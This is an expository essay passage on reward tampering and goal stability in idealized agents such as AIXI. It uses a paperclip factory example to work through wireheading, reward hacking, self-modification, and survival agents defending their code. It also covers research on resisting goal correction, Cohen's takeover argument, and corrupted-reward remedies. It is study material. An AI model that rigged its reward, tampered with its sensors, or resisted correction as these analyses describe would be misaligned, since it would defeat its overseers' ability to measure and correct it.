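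The paperclip factory shows how these four depend on one another. Let one model say that rewards follow the clips actually made, so that "rig" earns 0, and let the other say that they follow the counter, so that "rig" earns 1. Both predict a reward of 0.6 for "make", so no amount of honest work changes their relative weights. As before, one attempt at rigging is worthwhile if its probability of success exceeds $3/(2m+3)$ with *m* cycles left. If the counter model is *k* bits longer than the clip model, the agent considers it $2^k$ times less likely, and the condition becomes

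$$k<\log_2\frac{2m}{3}.$$

With one cycle left, the agent does not test even if the models are equally simple. With 100 cycles left, it tests when the counter model is at most 6 bits longer, and with a million cycles left, when it is at most 19 bits longer. A long life can therefore make up for a fairly strong bias against the counter model, but not for an arbitrarily strong one.

Cohen agrees that the third assumption fails for a program that only plays chess. In the distal model, winning brings reward. The proximal model has to describe a planet on which a computer judges the games, and if that takes 1,000 additional bits, testing is worthwhile only for an agent with more than $10^{301}$ cycles ahead of it. He thinks the assumption holds for an agent that does a wide range of useful work. Such an agent needs to know about cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model requires few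 additional bits. This seems plausible, but nobody has measured the difference in length between the two models for any realistic agent.

He also accepts that designers could deliberately violate other assumptions. He has designed an agent for which the second assumption fails, and the fourth fails for agents that care only about the near future, since a test takes up a large share of the time that matters to them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a short-sighted agent called BoMAI. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time the agent can affect the outside world, it has already received all its reward for that episode, so it gains nothing by seizing power there.

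BoMAI's only goal is still reward, but the room makes the reward signal harder to corrupt, which helps people get useful work from the agent. The paper also says AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually degenerates into reward hijacking. Hutter, one of the paper's authors, had thought in 2012 that AIXI would likely not hack its reward.

Other critics doubt that anything could seize control on the scale Cohen describes. One interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. An agent that also expected to fail might never tamper with its reward, because people would switch it off if it did. As long as it considered tampering too risky, it would behave like an agent that wanted what its designers wanted.

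### Reward as evidence about a hidden utility function

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to build an agent that uses reward only as evidence. They assume that there is a true utility function $u^*$, which assigns a value to each state of the environment, and that the agent doesn't know it. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s*. A judge who knows the true function looks at the state and sends its value, $u^*(s)$. Before this reaches the agent, it passes through a delusion function $d_s$, which represents any tampering with the agent's sensors, much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The agent observes

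$$r=d_s(u^*(s)).$$

If nobody has tampered with the sensors, $d_s$ leaves the value the judge sends unchanged, but an agent that has fixed its sensor at 1 observes 1 regardless of that value.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, gives the probabilities of the states that an action may lead to and of the rewards it will observe there. The second, *C*, gives the probability that each candidate utility function is the true one. When the agent observes reward *r* in state *s*, it discards every candidate that assigns a different value to *s*. It could then choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the candidates that will remain:

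$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\Big[\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\Big].$$

Every candidate for *u* that is consistent with the observation assigns the value *r* to *s*, so their average is also *r*. We can therefore replace the last sum with *r*, which makes $V(a)$ the expected reward. This learner makes the same choices as a reward maximizer, even though the reward seems to matter only as evidence about *u*.

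Everitt and Hutter give an example with a chess player that has two candidate functions.

| Result | First function, probability 2/3 | Second function, probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| agent loses | −1 | 1 |

The first function is the true one. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will observe a reward of 1 after a loss. Only the second function allows this, so the agent will conclude that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the agent chooses to lose. It has created its own evidence that losing was right. A value learner of Dewey's kind would do the same if its designers let it treat its own tampering as evidence.

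The remedy is a restriction on which actions the agent may take. An action qualifies only if, in every state it might lead to, the two sets of beliefs give each reward the same probability:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

Here $C(r\mid s)$ is the combined probability of the candidates that assign the value *r* to *s*. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but the candidates that assign this value have a combined probability of only 1/3. Because the two probabilities differ, the agent may not take this action. After an honest loss, both probabilities are 1/3, so the agent may lose honestly.

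For any permitted action, the agent's expected future belief in a candidate equals its present belief:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

An action's value then reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

and the observed reward has disappeared from it. An honest loss is worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers a neutral position. It still learns from any reward it observes, but it can't expect to shift its beliefs in a direction that suits it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge. Seeing milk in the fridge tells me that there is milk, but the decision to look inside should not.

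The designers don't have to list the ways of tampering in advance, because the agent can compare its two sets of beliefs. In a small simulation with 20 states, 10 candidate functions and rewards from −3 to 3, a reward maximizer always chose a state where a delusion made it observe a reward of 3. The restricted agent first worked out suitable probabilities for the candidate functions from two states that its designers knew to be free of delusion. It then chose only from the permitted actions, and under most settings none of these led to a delusion.

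The restriction removes the incentive to tamper but still allows some tampering. If the two chess functions were equally likely, reversing the sign of the reward after a loss would not change the probabilities of 1 and −1, so the restriction would allow it. The agent would then learn the wrong function. Everitt and Hutter argue that such tampering normally takes deliberate effort, which an agent without an incentive is unlikely to make. Their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave longer sequences of actions and rewards for later work.

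### A candidate that no reward can rule out

An agent can learn from a reward signal and still aim at the state of the environment, as long as someone chooses candidate functions for it that assign values to the environment and not to the signal. This result gives some support to the orthogonality argument.

In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter consider a utility function that values the output of the delusion function. This signal function is the proximal model treated as a candidate goal, and it always fits the observed rewards, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. In the paperclip factory, the clip function assigns 0.6 to "make" and 0 to "rig", while the signal function assigns 0.6 and 1. Suppose the agent gives the signal function probability *w*. Because "make" earns 0.6 under both functions, *w* doesn't change, even after a million cycles of honest work. If the agent simply followed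 its present beliefs, "rig" would have an expected value of *w*, and the agent would rig the counter whenever *w* exceeded 0.6.

The restriction would still rule out "rig" in this case, because the agent is certain of a reward of 1 while its candidates give that reward only a probability of *w*. But the restriction weakens as signal functions take up more of the probability. If all the candidates were signal functions, the two sets of beliefs would always agree, and the agent could tamper freely.

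The designers could include every computable utility function among the candidates. They would not have to find the paperclips in the agent's model themselves, but the signal function would also be a candidate. A prior that favours short descriptions would probably give it a large advantage, since "the number on the input tape" is much easier to specify than a paperclip. If its description were ten bits shorter than the clip function's, it would start out about a thousand times as likely. Alternatively, the designers could include only functions that ignore the signal, but they would then need to know which parts of the agent's model represent the world and which represent its sensors. This is a form of the ontology identification problem.

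Everitt and Hutter think the signal function might have too little weight to cause trouble, and that including every computable function may be reasonably safe. They also ask whether simplicity priors over environments and over utility functions would be consistent enough with each other for their theorem to hold approximately. If so, the result would be much closer to AIXI, but they leave the question open.

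### What to do when rewards may be false

The judge in the chess example always sends the true value, so only the agent's own tampering can make a reward false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) allows for errors of any origin, including software bugs and deceived supervisors. In its model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function determines how they differ. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

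They first prove an impossibility result. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 while baking cakes. The readings may be accurate, or both may be the reverse of the truth. If the robot spends *n* of its 100 steps in the shower, it earns a true reward of *n* in the first case and $100-n$ in the second. These add up to 100, so in one case it earns at most 50, while a robot that knew the truth would have earned 100. No robot can therefore guarantee a loss of less than 50, which is half of what the worst possible robot could lose.

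Everitt and colleagues show that if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, no policy's worst-case regret is less than half the largest regret possible, regardless of the number of states. Regret here is the true reward the agent loses by not knowing which world it is in. The result holds because each possible world has a mirror image that gives the agent the same observations but has the true rewards reversed.

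Modest assumptions about corruption don't solve the problem either. Suppose at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and high true rewards are common. An agent that treats rewards only as evidence can still settle on a state that looks best but is corrupt and nearly worthless. With ten risky states, it can lose an average of 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1, and a plain reward maximizer can lose just as much. These are worst cases, and the agent that treats rewards as evidence does as well as possible on average under its own prior. The prior therefore has to supply information missing from the rewards.

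The agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn one state's reward while in another. Suppose there are two states, with true rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them distorts the rewards the agent observes while there.

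| Kind of feedback | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| own state only | state 1 pays 0 | state 2 pays 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| decoupled | state 1 pays 0, state 2 pays 1 | state 1 pays 0, state 2 pays 1 | 0 and 1 |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt. More generally, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. The agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state that is certainly safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. For instance, if at most one state is corrupt, observing a reward from three states is enough, because at least two of them must be right. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average loss per step falls towards zero.

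Such feedback could come from stories, a supervisor's behaviour, or careful human evaluations of situations the agent isn't currently in. In the paperclip factory, a supervisor might tell the agent in advance that a high reading above an empty tray is worth nothing. The rigged counter would not affect this message. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) similarly finds that an agent cannot manipulate a learning process it cannot influence. It mentions an algorithm that asks its user for a secret password and earns a reward if the user enters it correctly, so the algorithm has a reason to reveal the password.

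This is compatible with Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's claim that no observation can refute the proximal hypothesis, because the two results rest on different assumptions. If every source might be false in the same way, Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result still applies to decoupled feedback, because the agent can't tell a world without corruption from one with consistent corruption everywhere. Their positive result assumes a limit on the number of corrupt states. A universal agent doesn't start with that assumption, and its prior can at most make widespread deception unlikely. Their agent also observes its state directly, so it never has to work out which parts of an unreadable program represent paperclips.

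### Training by reward

The agents discussed so far either maximize reward by definition or reason about what it means, but most real systems trained by reinforcement learning don't obviously do either. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training by reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily making reward its goal.

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Someone who trains a system by rewarding it for eating pizza could test this by having it choose between the reward without the pizza and the pizza without the reward. Many people expected highly intelligent trained systems to choose the reward, but Turner strongly disagrees.

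His reason becomes clearer in one of the simplest training methods, called REINFORCE. A neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$ gives each action *a* a probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ in situation *s*. After the network has acted and earned a reward *R*, the training program changes those numbers:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old value of $\theta$. The last term is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely, and $\alpha$ scales the step. A larger reward strengthens the action more. But the reward appears only in the training program's update, so the network does not have to receive it as an input, predict it or have any concept of it.

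Suppose such a network controls the paperclip maker and initially rigs the counter once in a million cycles. In 1,000 cycles of training, it has about a 0.1 percent chance of ever doing so. If it never does, training cannot strengthen "rig", even though "rig" yields more reward than "make", and each reward of 0.6 for making clips makes rigging rarer. AIXI doesn't have to take an action by chance to learn its value, and it would try rigging on purpose if it expected enough reward from the attempt.

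Turner's argument therefore concerns learned policies, not AIXI. In 2023 he added a note limiting it to "model-free" methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without using a model of the world to plan for reward. AIXI does plan for reward, and its formula defines reward as the quantity to maximize, so there is no need to guess what goal training might have given it. Some of the dispute over Turner's essay comes from treating the training algorithm and the resulting policy as one agent. One reader pointed out that the algorithm can select for high reward while the policy it produces aims at something else.

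In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen replies that a capable policy would have to track reward in some form. He imagines a system that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. It has to find out what counts as success in each game, so it needs to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

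The reply is strong for systems that keep learning new tasks from feedback, but much weaker for a system with one fixed task. Cohen says that a chess program may "believe" that reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win, and he regards these descriptions as equivalent. If they are, he accepts that training can produce a policy that reliably aims at the result rather than the reward signal. He attributes this to an enormous bias towards the distal model, in which reward comes from the result itself. The orthogonality thesis does not depend on how an agent got its goal.

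### Score or task in trained systems

When a trained system exploits its reward function, its behavior often fits more than one view of its goal. In a well-known early case from 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. As Everitt and colleagues recount, the boat kept circling a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The agent clearly didn't have the goal its designers intended. It might have wanted points, but it might also have wanted to hit targets, or have had no goal, only a habit of turning that had worked well in training.

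One could try to separate these possibilities by leaving the targets in place but no longer awarding points for them. An agent that wanted points would eventually stop circling if it could see that the points had stopped. A policy that never receives its reward as an input would keep circling, because nothing it observes would have changed. *Two Notions of a Goal* makes a related distinction between the states that an agent aims for and the measure by which it learns to aim for them. Once training ends, an agent can keep pursuing those states without responding to the measure.

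Sometimes a policy seems to pursue neither the reward nor the intended task. In a standard example, a video game character earns a reward for reaching a star, which is always at the right-hand edge of the screen during training. When the designers move the star to the left, the character still runs to the right. The training data fitted both reaching the star and running right, and training happened to produce the second, unintended goal, which is no more about reward than the first. Cohen expects this kind of mistake to limit how capable a system can become, because a more capable system would notice that both explanations were possible and check which was correct.

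The same uncertainty affects current language models. One critic of Turner's essay argued that they do optimize reward, citing as proof their reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. Another reader asked whether any theorem or paper had established this. Even a model trying to find out how its scorer worked would not settle the matter, because a system that wanted a high score would do this, but so might one that wanted to do the assigned task and needed to know what counted as doing it. A clearer test would offer the system a choice between the two, as in Turner's definition, with neither option looking like the task it had been set.

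### People as an example

People may be the best available evidence that creatures shaped by reward can have goals about the world. They learn much through pleasure and pain, yet many seem to care about things they will never perceive, such as what happens to their children after they die. *Two Notions of a Goal* argues that people are born with very few aims, such as suckling, and learn most of the others from feedback during their lives. If this is right, learning from reward can produce aims that are not about reward.

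In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought people would have good reason to refuse it, and many people say they would refuse. Everitt and Hutter use the example to explain how their agents differ. A reward maximizer would enter a machine that produced the most pleasant delusions but left its user useless to the real world, while an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

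What people say about the machine is still weak evidence about their final goals, because they may doubt that it would work as promised or simply prefer the life they know. A better question might be whether they would leave the machine if they learned that they had been in it all along. Someone who chose to stay would not have shown that they cared only about experiences, since their friends and projects would be inside it. Nobody has had to make the choice for real. Many people take drugs that offer a crude version of this choice, but most do not give up everything else for them.

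A person could refuse the machine and still be seeking reward. The thought of abandoning one's family is painful now, before the machine can remove the pain, so a person who always avoided the most painful thought would refuse. AIXI, by contrast, adds up the rewards it expects over its whole life, so it would accept a moment's discomfort for decades of bliss. If people do refuse, they are not reward maximizers in AIXI's sense.

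A similar argument is based on evolution, which selects for the number of surviving descendants, although few people make that number their goal. In the interview, Cohen replied that evolution is slow, fairly crude and still acting on us. He expects better training methods to eliminate policies that fail to maximize reward much faster than evolution has eliminated people with other aims. He could be right about future training methods, but people with other aims still exist.

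The example of humans shows at most that goals about the world are compatible with human-level intelligence. It does not show, as the orthogonality thesis requires, that such goals can persist at every higher level, or that almost any goal could replace them. People also manage with only a rough idea of what their goals refer to. Someone who cares about their children can usually recognize them, but could not write a rule that would find them in an arbitrary program.

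## Whether the goal survives when the agent is part of the world

A drug or an injury can change what a person cares about, because a person's brain is part of the world. AIXI can't lose its goal this way. Hutter defined it as standing outside its environment, so nothing that happens there can alter its formula. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them.

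An agent that made real paperclips would be part of the physical world, so its actions could change its camera, the memory that holds its history, and the program that contains its utility function. Such an agent might stop pursuing paperclips, or it might keep pursuing them but choose badly because it misjudges the effects of altering itself. Only the first would be a loss of the goal, since the second would just make the agent worse at achieving it.

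### An agent whose code the environment can rewrite

The delusion box lets an agent change its percepts but not its program. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast device outside that environment runs whatever code is stored there. Each action now includes a description of the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from what the agent proposed. The agent can therefore die, in the sense that other code replaces it.

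A survival agent, by comparison, gets a utility of 1 in each cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It explores only to learn about dangers, and it may stop exploring permanently. If it comes to believe that a certain action would delete its code for one cycle, it may never try that action again, even if the danger has passed.

Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reward agent behaves exactly like the survival agent under these conditions:

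- The agent knows its true environment and plans as far ahead as the survival agent does.
- Only two programs can ever run: the original code and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box output 0.
- The agent still receives full information about the world, including the true reward, when the box replaces its reward.

While the original code is running, the agent has the box deliver a reward of 1, since anything less would not be optimal. Once the simpleton is running, the box delivers 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, so the two agents have the same utility function and make the same choices.

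In the paperclip factory, such an agent gains nothing by making clips, because its reward is already at the maximum. It can devote all its ordinary actions to guarding its hardware. This argument depends on the simpleton setting the box to 0. If this replacement program left the box at 1, the reward would continue, and the agent would have no reason to defend its code.

Ring and Orseau think the result applies more generally and expect learning agents to behave like survival agents in the limit, but they do not prove this. The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice because using the box keeps it from seeing threats. It might first look for a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar conflict. The knowledge-seeking agent must also survive, but survival alone is not enough because its code can remain intact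 while it learns nothing.

None of these agents has a utility function that counts clips in a model of the world. An agent with one would usually protect its code too, but only as a means of making clips, since a simpleton makes none. It would agree to be replaced by a program that made 9 clips per cycle instead of 6, while the survival agent would refuse. The survival result therefore strengthens the case that reward maximizers all want the same thing, but it isn't evidence against agents having goals about clips.

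### The Simpleton Gambit

In Orseau and Ring's companion paper, an agent can rewrite itself and is given an incentive to do so. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry, the agent is offered an action that brings more reward than any other could, but afterwards it can only take some default action. The entry says that a utility maximizer would accept. An agent that wrongly believed it was facing such an offer would end up with little reward and no way to recover.

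A clip maximizer that could otherwise make only 600 clips should accept an offer of 1,000 real clips in exchange for its future choices, because it gets more of what it wants. In the more troubling version, the offer is instead to replace the agent's utility function with one that gives every possible future the highest value.

The researcher who proposed a utility function over histories in 2012 examined this version. She imagined a screen that shows the agent's utility function and may show a different one in later cycles, then compared three agents that use these functions differently. A reader then suggested a fourth. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* later introduced the terms "ignorant", "hedonistic" and "realistic", which closely fit three of the four.

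Suppose the paperclip agent has 100 cycles left and gets 0.1 for each clip, up to 1 per cycle. Accepting the gambit takes no time, so the agent makes 6 clips in the current cycle either way. If it accepts, it does nothing after that cycle.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignorant | by its present function, expecting to go on choosing by it | 60 | 60 |
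| hedonistic | each cycle by the function it has in that cycle | 60 | 99.6 |
| hindsight | everything by the function it has at the end | 60 | 100 |
| realistic | by its present function, expecting its later self to choose by the new one | 60 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic and hindsight agents accept. The researcher thought the hindsight agent would take every such opportunity, while the hedonistic agent would weigh its present loss against its future bliss, as people sometimes do. She preferred the hedonistic agent of the three and invited readers to find its flaws. When a reader asked why it would not wirehead, she agreed that it could, depending on how many cycles remained and how much it would immediately lose by changing.

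The ignorant agent expects to go on making clips whether or not it accepts the change, so it has no preference unless its utility function depends on the change itself. An offer of one extra clip would be enough to persuade it to accept, and it would end up making 7 clips instead of 600.

A reader used a two-move game to show what the ignorant agent overlooks. The agent sends A or B, then A or B again. Before the second move, its utility function changes in a way it can predict.

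| Moves | Value under the first function | Value under the changed function |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | −1 |
| A, B | −1 | 10 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 |

The ignorant agent starts with A because it expects to send A again. After the change it sends B, and the result is worth −1 by its original utility function. A realistic agent foresees this and starts with B. Its later self also sends B, and the result is worth 1. The reader who proposed the realistic agent compared it to a group of agents with different utility functions playing a game against each other. At first, the researcher thought the realistic agent was just the hedonistic agent. After working out a corrected formula, she wrote that it was not really AIXI anymore but that she liked it.

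### When an agent keeps its utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove these comparisons as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action also selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next cycle. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any such change at any time, so that a proof of safety also covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

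One of their examples is a chess program with a bug in its text interface. The program can set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board, by submitting a certain command instead of a move. A hedonistic agent would do this, and they prove that such a change is optimal for it regardless of its original goal. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to stay switched on, like a survival agent. For an ignorant agent, changing itself makes no difference to the value it calculates, so it might destroy its own goal by accident.

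A realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Suppose it considers a successor that would act badly after some percept, as judged by the agent's present function. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so that successor has a lower expected value than one that always acts well, and the agent does not choose it. The same reasoning applies in every later cycle. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, if the new program chooses equally good actions.

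*Model-based Utility Functions* had already established a weaker result. Hibbard's agent chooses an action together with the policy it will follow next, and he proves that it keeps its original policy. A strictly better policy would have to do strictly better after at least one possible observation. But the original policy already selects the best combination of action and next policy after every observation, so no other policy can be strictly better.

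His proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, and that it discounts the future at a constant rate. The constant rate prevents a conflict between the agent and its later self. An agent that always looks 100 cycles ahead would keep postponing its decision to stop. It would have a reason to rewrite itself, because it would value a successor that stopped after 100 cycles more than one that kept waiting.

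If an agent changes itself only for a strict gain, it stays the same when there is a tie. Everitt and colleagues observe that with this requirement Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, since they are merely indifferent to change. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. But it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that neither its utility nor its beliefs about percepts depend on the modifications it has made. The theorem also does not cover changes to the utility function made by someone else.

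These assumptions exclude some situations in which an agent would advance its goal by giving it up. Suppose a supplier reads the agent's code and delivers 1,000 clips if the agent now wants staples. An agent that wants clips and expects to make only 600 itself should rewrite its goal, because doing so produces more clips.

The theorems also give goals about the world no advantage over goals about inputs. Hibbard notes that his proposition is not limited to model-based utility functions, and Everitt and colleagues warn that their chess program might still alter the board's software so that it reports wins. A realistic reward maximizer would keep its goal of maximizing reward and tamper with the reward counter, while a hedonistic clip maker would abandon clips. To keep making clips, an agent needs both a utility function about clips and the realistic way of judging the future.

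An agent that keeps its goal can also be a problem for its designers. A realistic agent with the first draft of the diamond goal, which rewarded graphite, would have resisted having it corrected. Everitt and colleagues expect similar resistance if designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns, since the agent would rather become one that has stopped learning. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. These are problems with controlling the agent, and they don't cast doubt on whether it has the goal.

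A more serious doubt arises because AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose every future action, even when a count of clips replaces the sum of rewards. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on the assumption that actions never affect the agent itself are typically ignorant in their sense. On real hardware, a universal agent with a goal about clips might therefore lose the goal by mistake, even though it would never prefer reward to clips. Everitt and colleagues name learning the consequences of self-modification as an important next step for the theory. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* addresses part of this problem with agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value, and it proposes a way to keep them from corrupting the source of their rewards.

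### What AIXI predicts about its own hardware

An agent can misjudge its own destruction without any change to its utility function. Suppose the paperclip agent could melt down the steel around its processor and make 50 clips at once, which would wreck the processor. With 100 cycles left, this yields 50 clips instead of 600. But if the agent assumes that its later actions will still work, it expects

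$$50+99\times 6=644$$

clips, and it melts the steel.

In some of AIXI's environment programs, its outputs stop having any effect once the processor is gone. If these programs have a combined probability *s*, melting the steel is worth $50+(1-s)\cdot 594$ clips, and the agent refrains when *s* is above about 7.4 percent. AIXI can't test whether these programs are right by melting the steel, because it would not survive, but it might still learn from watching other machines break.

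In online discussions of AIXI running on real hardware, people disagreed about how far such learning could go. One participant found it hard to believe that AIXI could never learn facts about its own body that people learn easily. He argued that a program could simulate a robot in a room, including its circuits, and that AIXI would give the program more weight as its predictions came true. He later noticed that such a program would compute the signals on the robot's input wires from events in the room, but take the signals on its output wires from the action AIXI is considering. Even if a laser cut the simulated robot in half, the program would still accept the next action as if it came from an intact agent.

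Another participant answered that AIXI also considers programs in which its actions have no effect after a certain time and a successor takes control. This is right, but the successor has to be computable, so it can't be AIXI itself. AIXI would also have to give such programs enough weight before it altered itself, when it had not yet seen the result. Participants on both sides agreed that irreversible mistakes are a hard problem for any agent that starts out knowing nothing. If one world punishes an action forever and another punishes the agent forever for not taking it, no agent can do well in both.

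The essay that prompted this exchange described a game in which AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, fails even with unlimited practice. A robot with cargo worth 1 dollar meets a trader with cargo worth 100 dollars. The trader will swap only if the robot's program shows that the robot is bound to drop its cargo in the next step. A short fixed program can meet this condition, but AIXItl cannot, because it controls only its output and not the rest of its code. In a second game, both players get 2 points for cooperating, but the trader stops cooperating if it detects the heat of a large calculation. AIXItl runs a huge number of programs in every cycle, so it always gives off heat and gets 1 point.

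One reader designed a way around the first failure. AIXItl would propose a new program, the machine would run it, and a backup would then restore AIXItl. This would let the machine rewrite its own code, but AIXItl would still not understand that it could die and would have no control over the backup. The essay's author said only that AIXItl is not an ideal agent once it has a body. The failures reduce its competence in the same way whether its goal is points, clips or staples.

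An agent that does expect to die has to assign a value to death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), who treat the missing probability in AIXI's predictions as the agent's chance of death, find that rescaling the rewards can change its behaviour radically. For example, if death brings no further reward, an agent that earns 0.6 per cycle prefers 100 more cycles to dying. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, those cycles are worth −40, and the agent prefers to die. Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only when the agent's choices do not affect how long it lives. A function that counts clips need not have this problem, because clips stay in the tray after the agent has stopped.

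The environment may also be able to alter the agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) consider environments that can modify the agent's record of its own history, and show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour can be optimal. For a clip maker, a falsified record is mainly a source of error. It could threaten the goal itself if the designers defined utility by whatever the memory contains at the end. The agent could then hang a photograph of a full tray in front of its camera and erase the record of having done so. The goal would be input-directed again, because the agent could achieve it by faking its memory.

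### Putting the agent into its own hypotheses

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to let its hypotheses explain its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both.

Wyeth and Hutter first prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment, which returns each action to the agent as its next percept. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule. Wyeth and Hutter choose these sequences to be as misleading as possible, and no program can generate them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. If they rescale its predictions so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to 1, joint AIXI does learn every deterministic environment that returns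 percepts forever. Whether this extends to environments with chance events remains open.

Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence about the world, which can distort its choices. In the earlier example of the stuck counter, the agent could spend a cycle on a service, and there was a 10 percent chance that the tray was empty. Suppose that, under its hypotheses, the agent would order a service 95 percent of the time if the tray were empty and 5 percent of the time if it were not. Deciding to skip the service then lowers the agent's probability that the tray is empty from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, which makes skipping look better than it is.

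| Choice | Expected clips, action not counted as evidence | Expected clips, action counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| make throughout | 540 | 596.5 |
| service, then make | 594 | 594 |

The agent skips the service, although this does nothing to repair the counter. It still wants clips. Whether its choice is a mistake depends on whether actions should count as evidence in this way, which decision theorists dispute.

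Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which other researchers introduced in 2015. It relies on a reflective oracle. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, and a *reflective* oracle answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle. It answers at random where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include machines with access to this oracle, so they can include agents as powerful as itself. They can also describe the process that produces its own actions, which removes the difficulty that joint AIXI faces.

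Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective AIXI approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a procedure that runs indefinitely can approximate a suitable oracle. This gives reflective AIXI a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI. Its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program. Like AIXI, it also maximizes reward, so understanding itself better would help it avoid melting its own processor but would not give it a goal about things in the outside world, such as paperclips.

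A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and plans only one step ahead. It works if the policies it considers include an optimal one. Wyeth and Hutter say reflective oracles make this easy to arrange, citing a forthcoming proof with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) begins with agents that share their storage with the environment and ends with agents that the environment computes entirely. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

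This version has an unexpected advantage for goals about the world, because clips on the tape are no more hidden than the agent is. A designer could therefore rank collections of bits by how many clips each would lead to. But the ranking is the designer's, and the top-ranked bits might be either a realistic clip maximizer or a simple press that happens to suit this particular factory and has no goal of its own.
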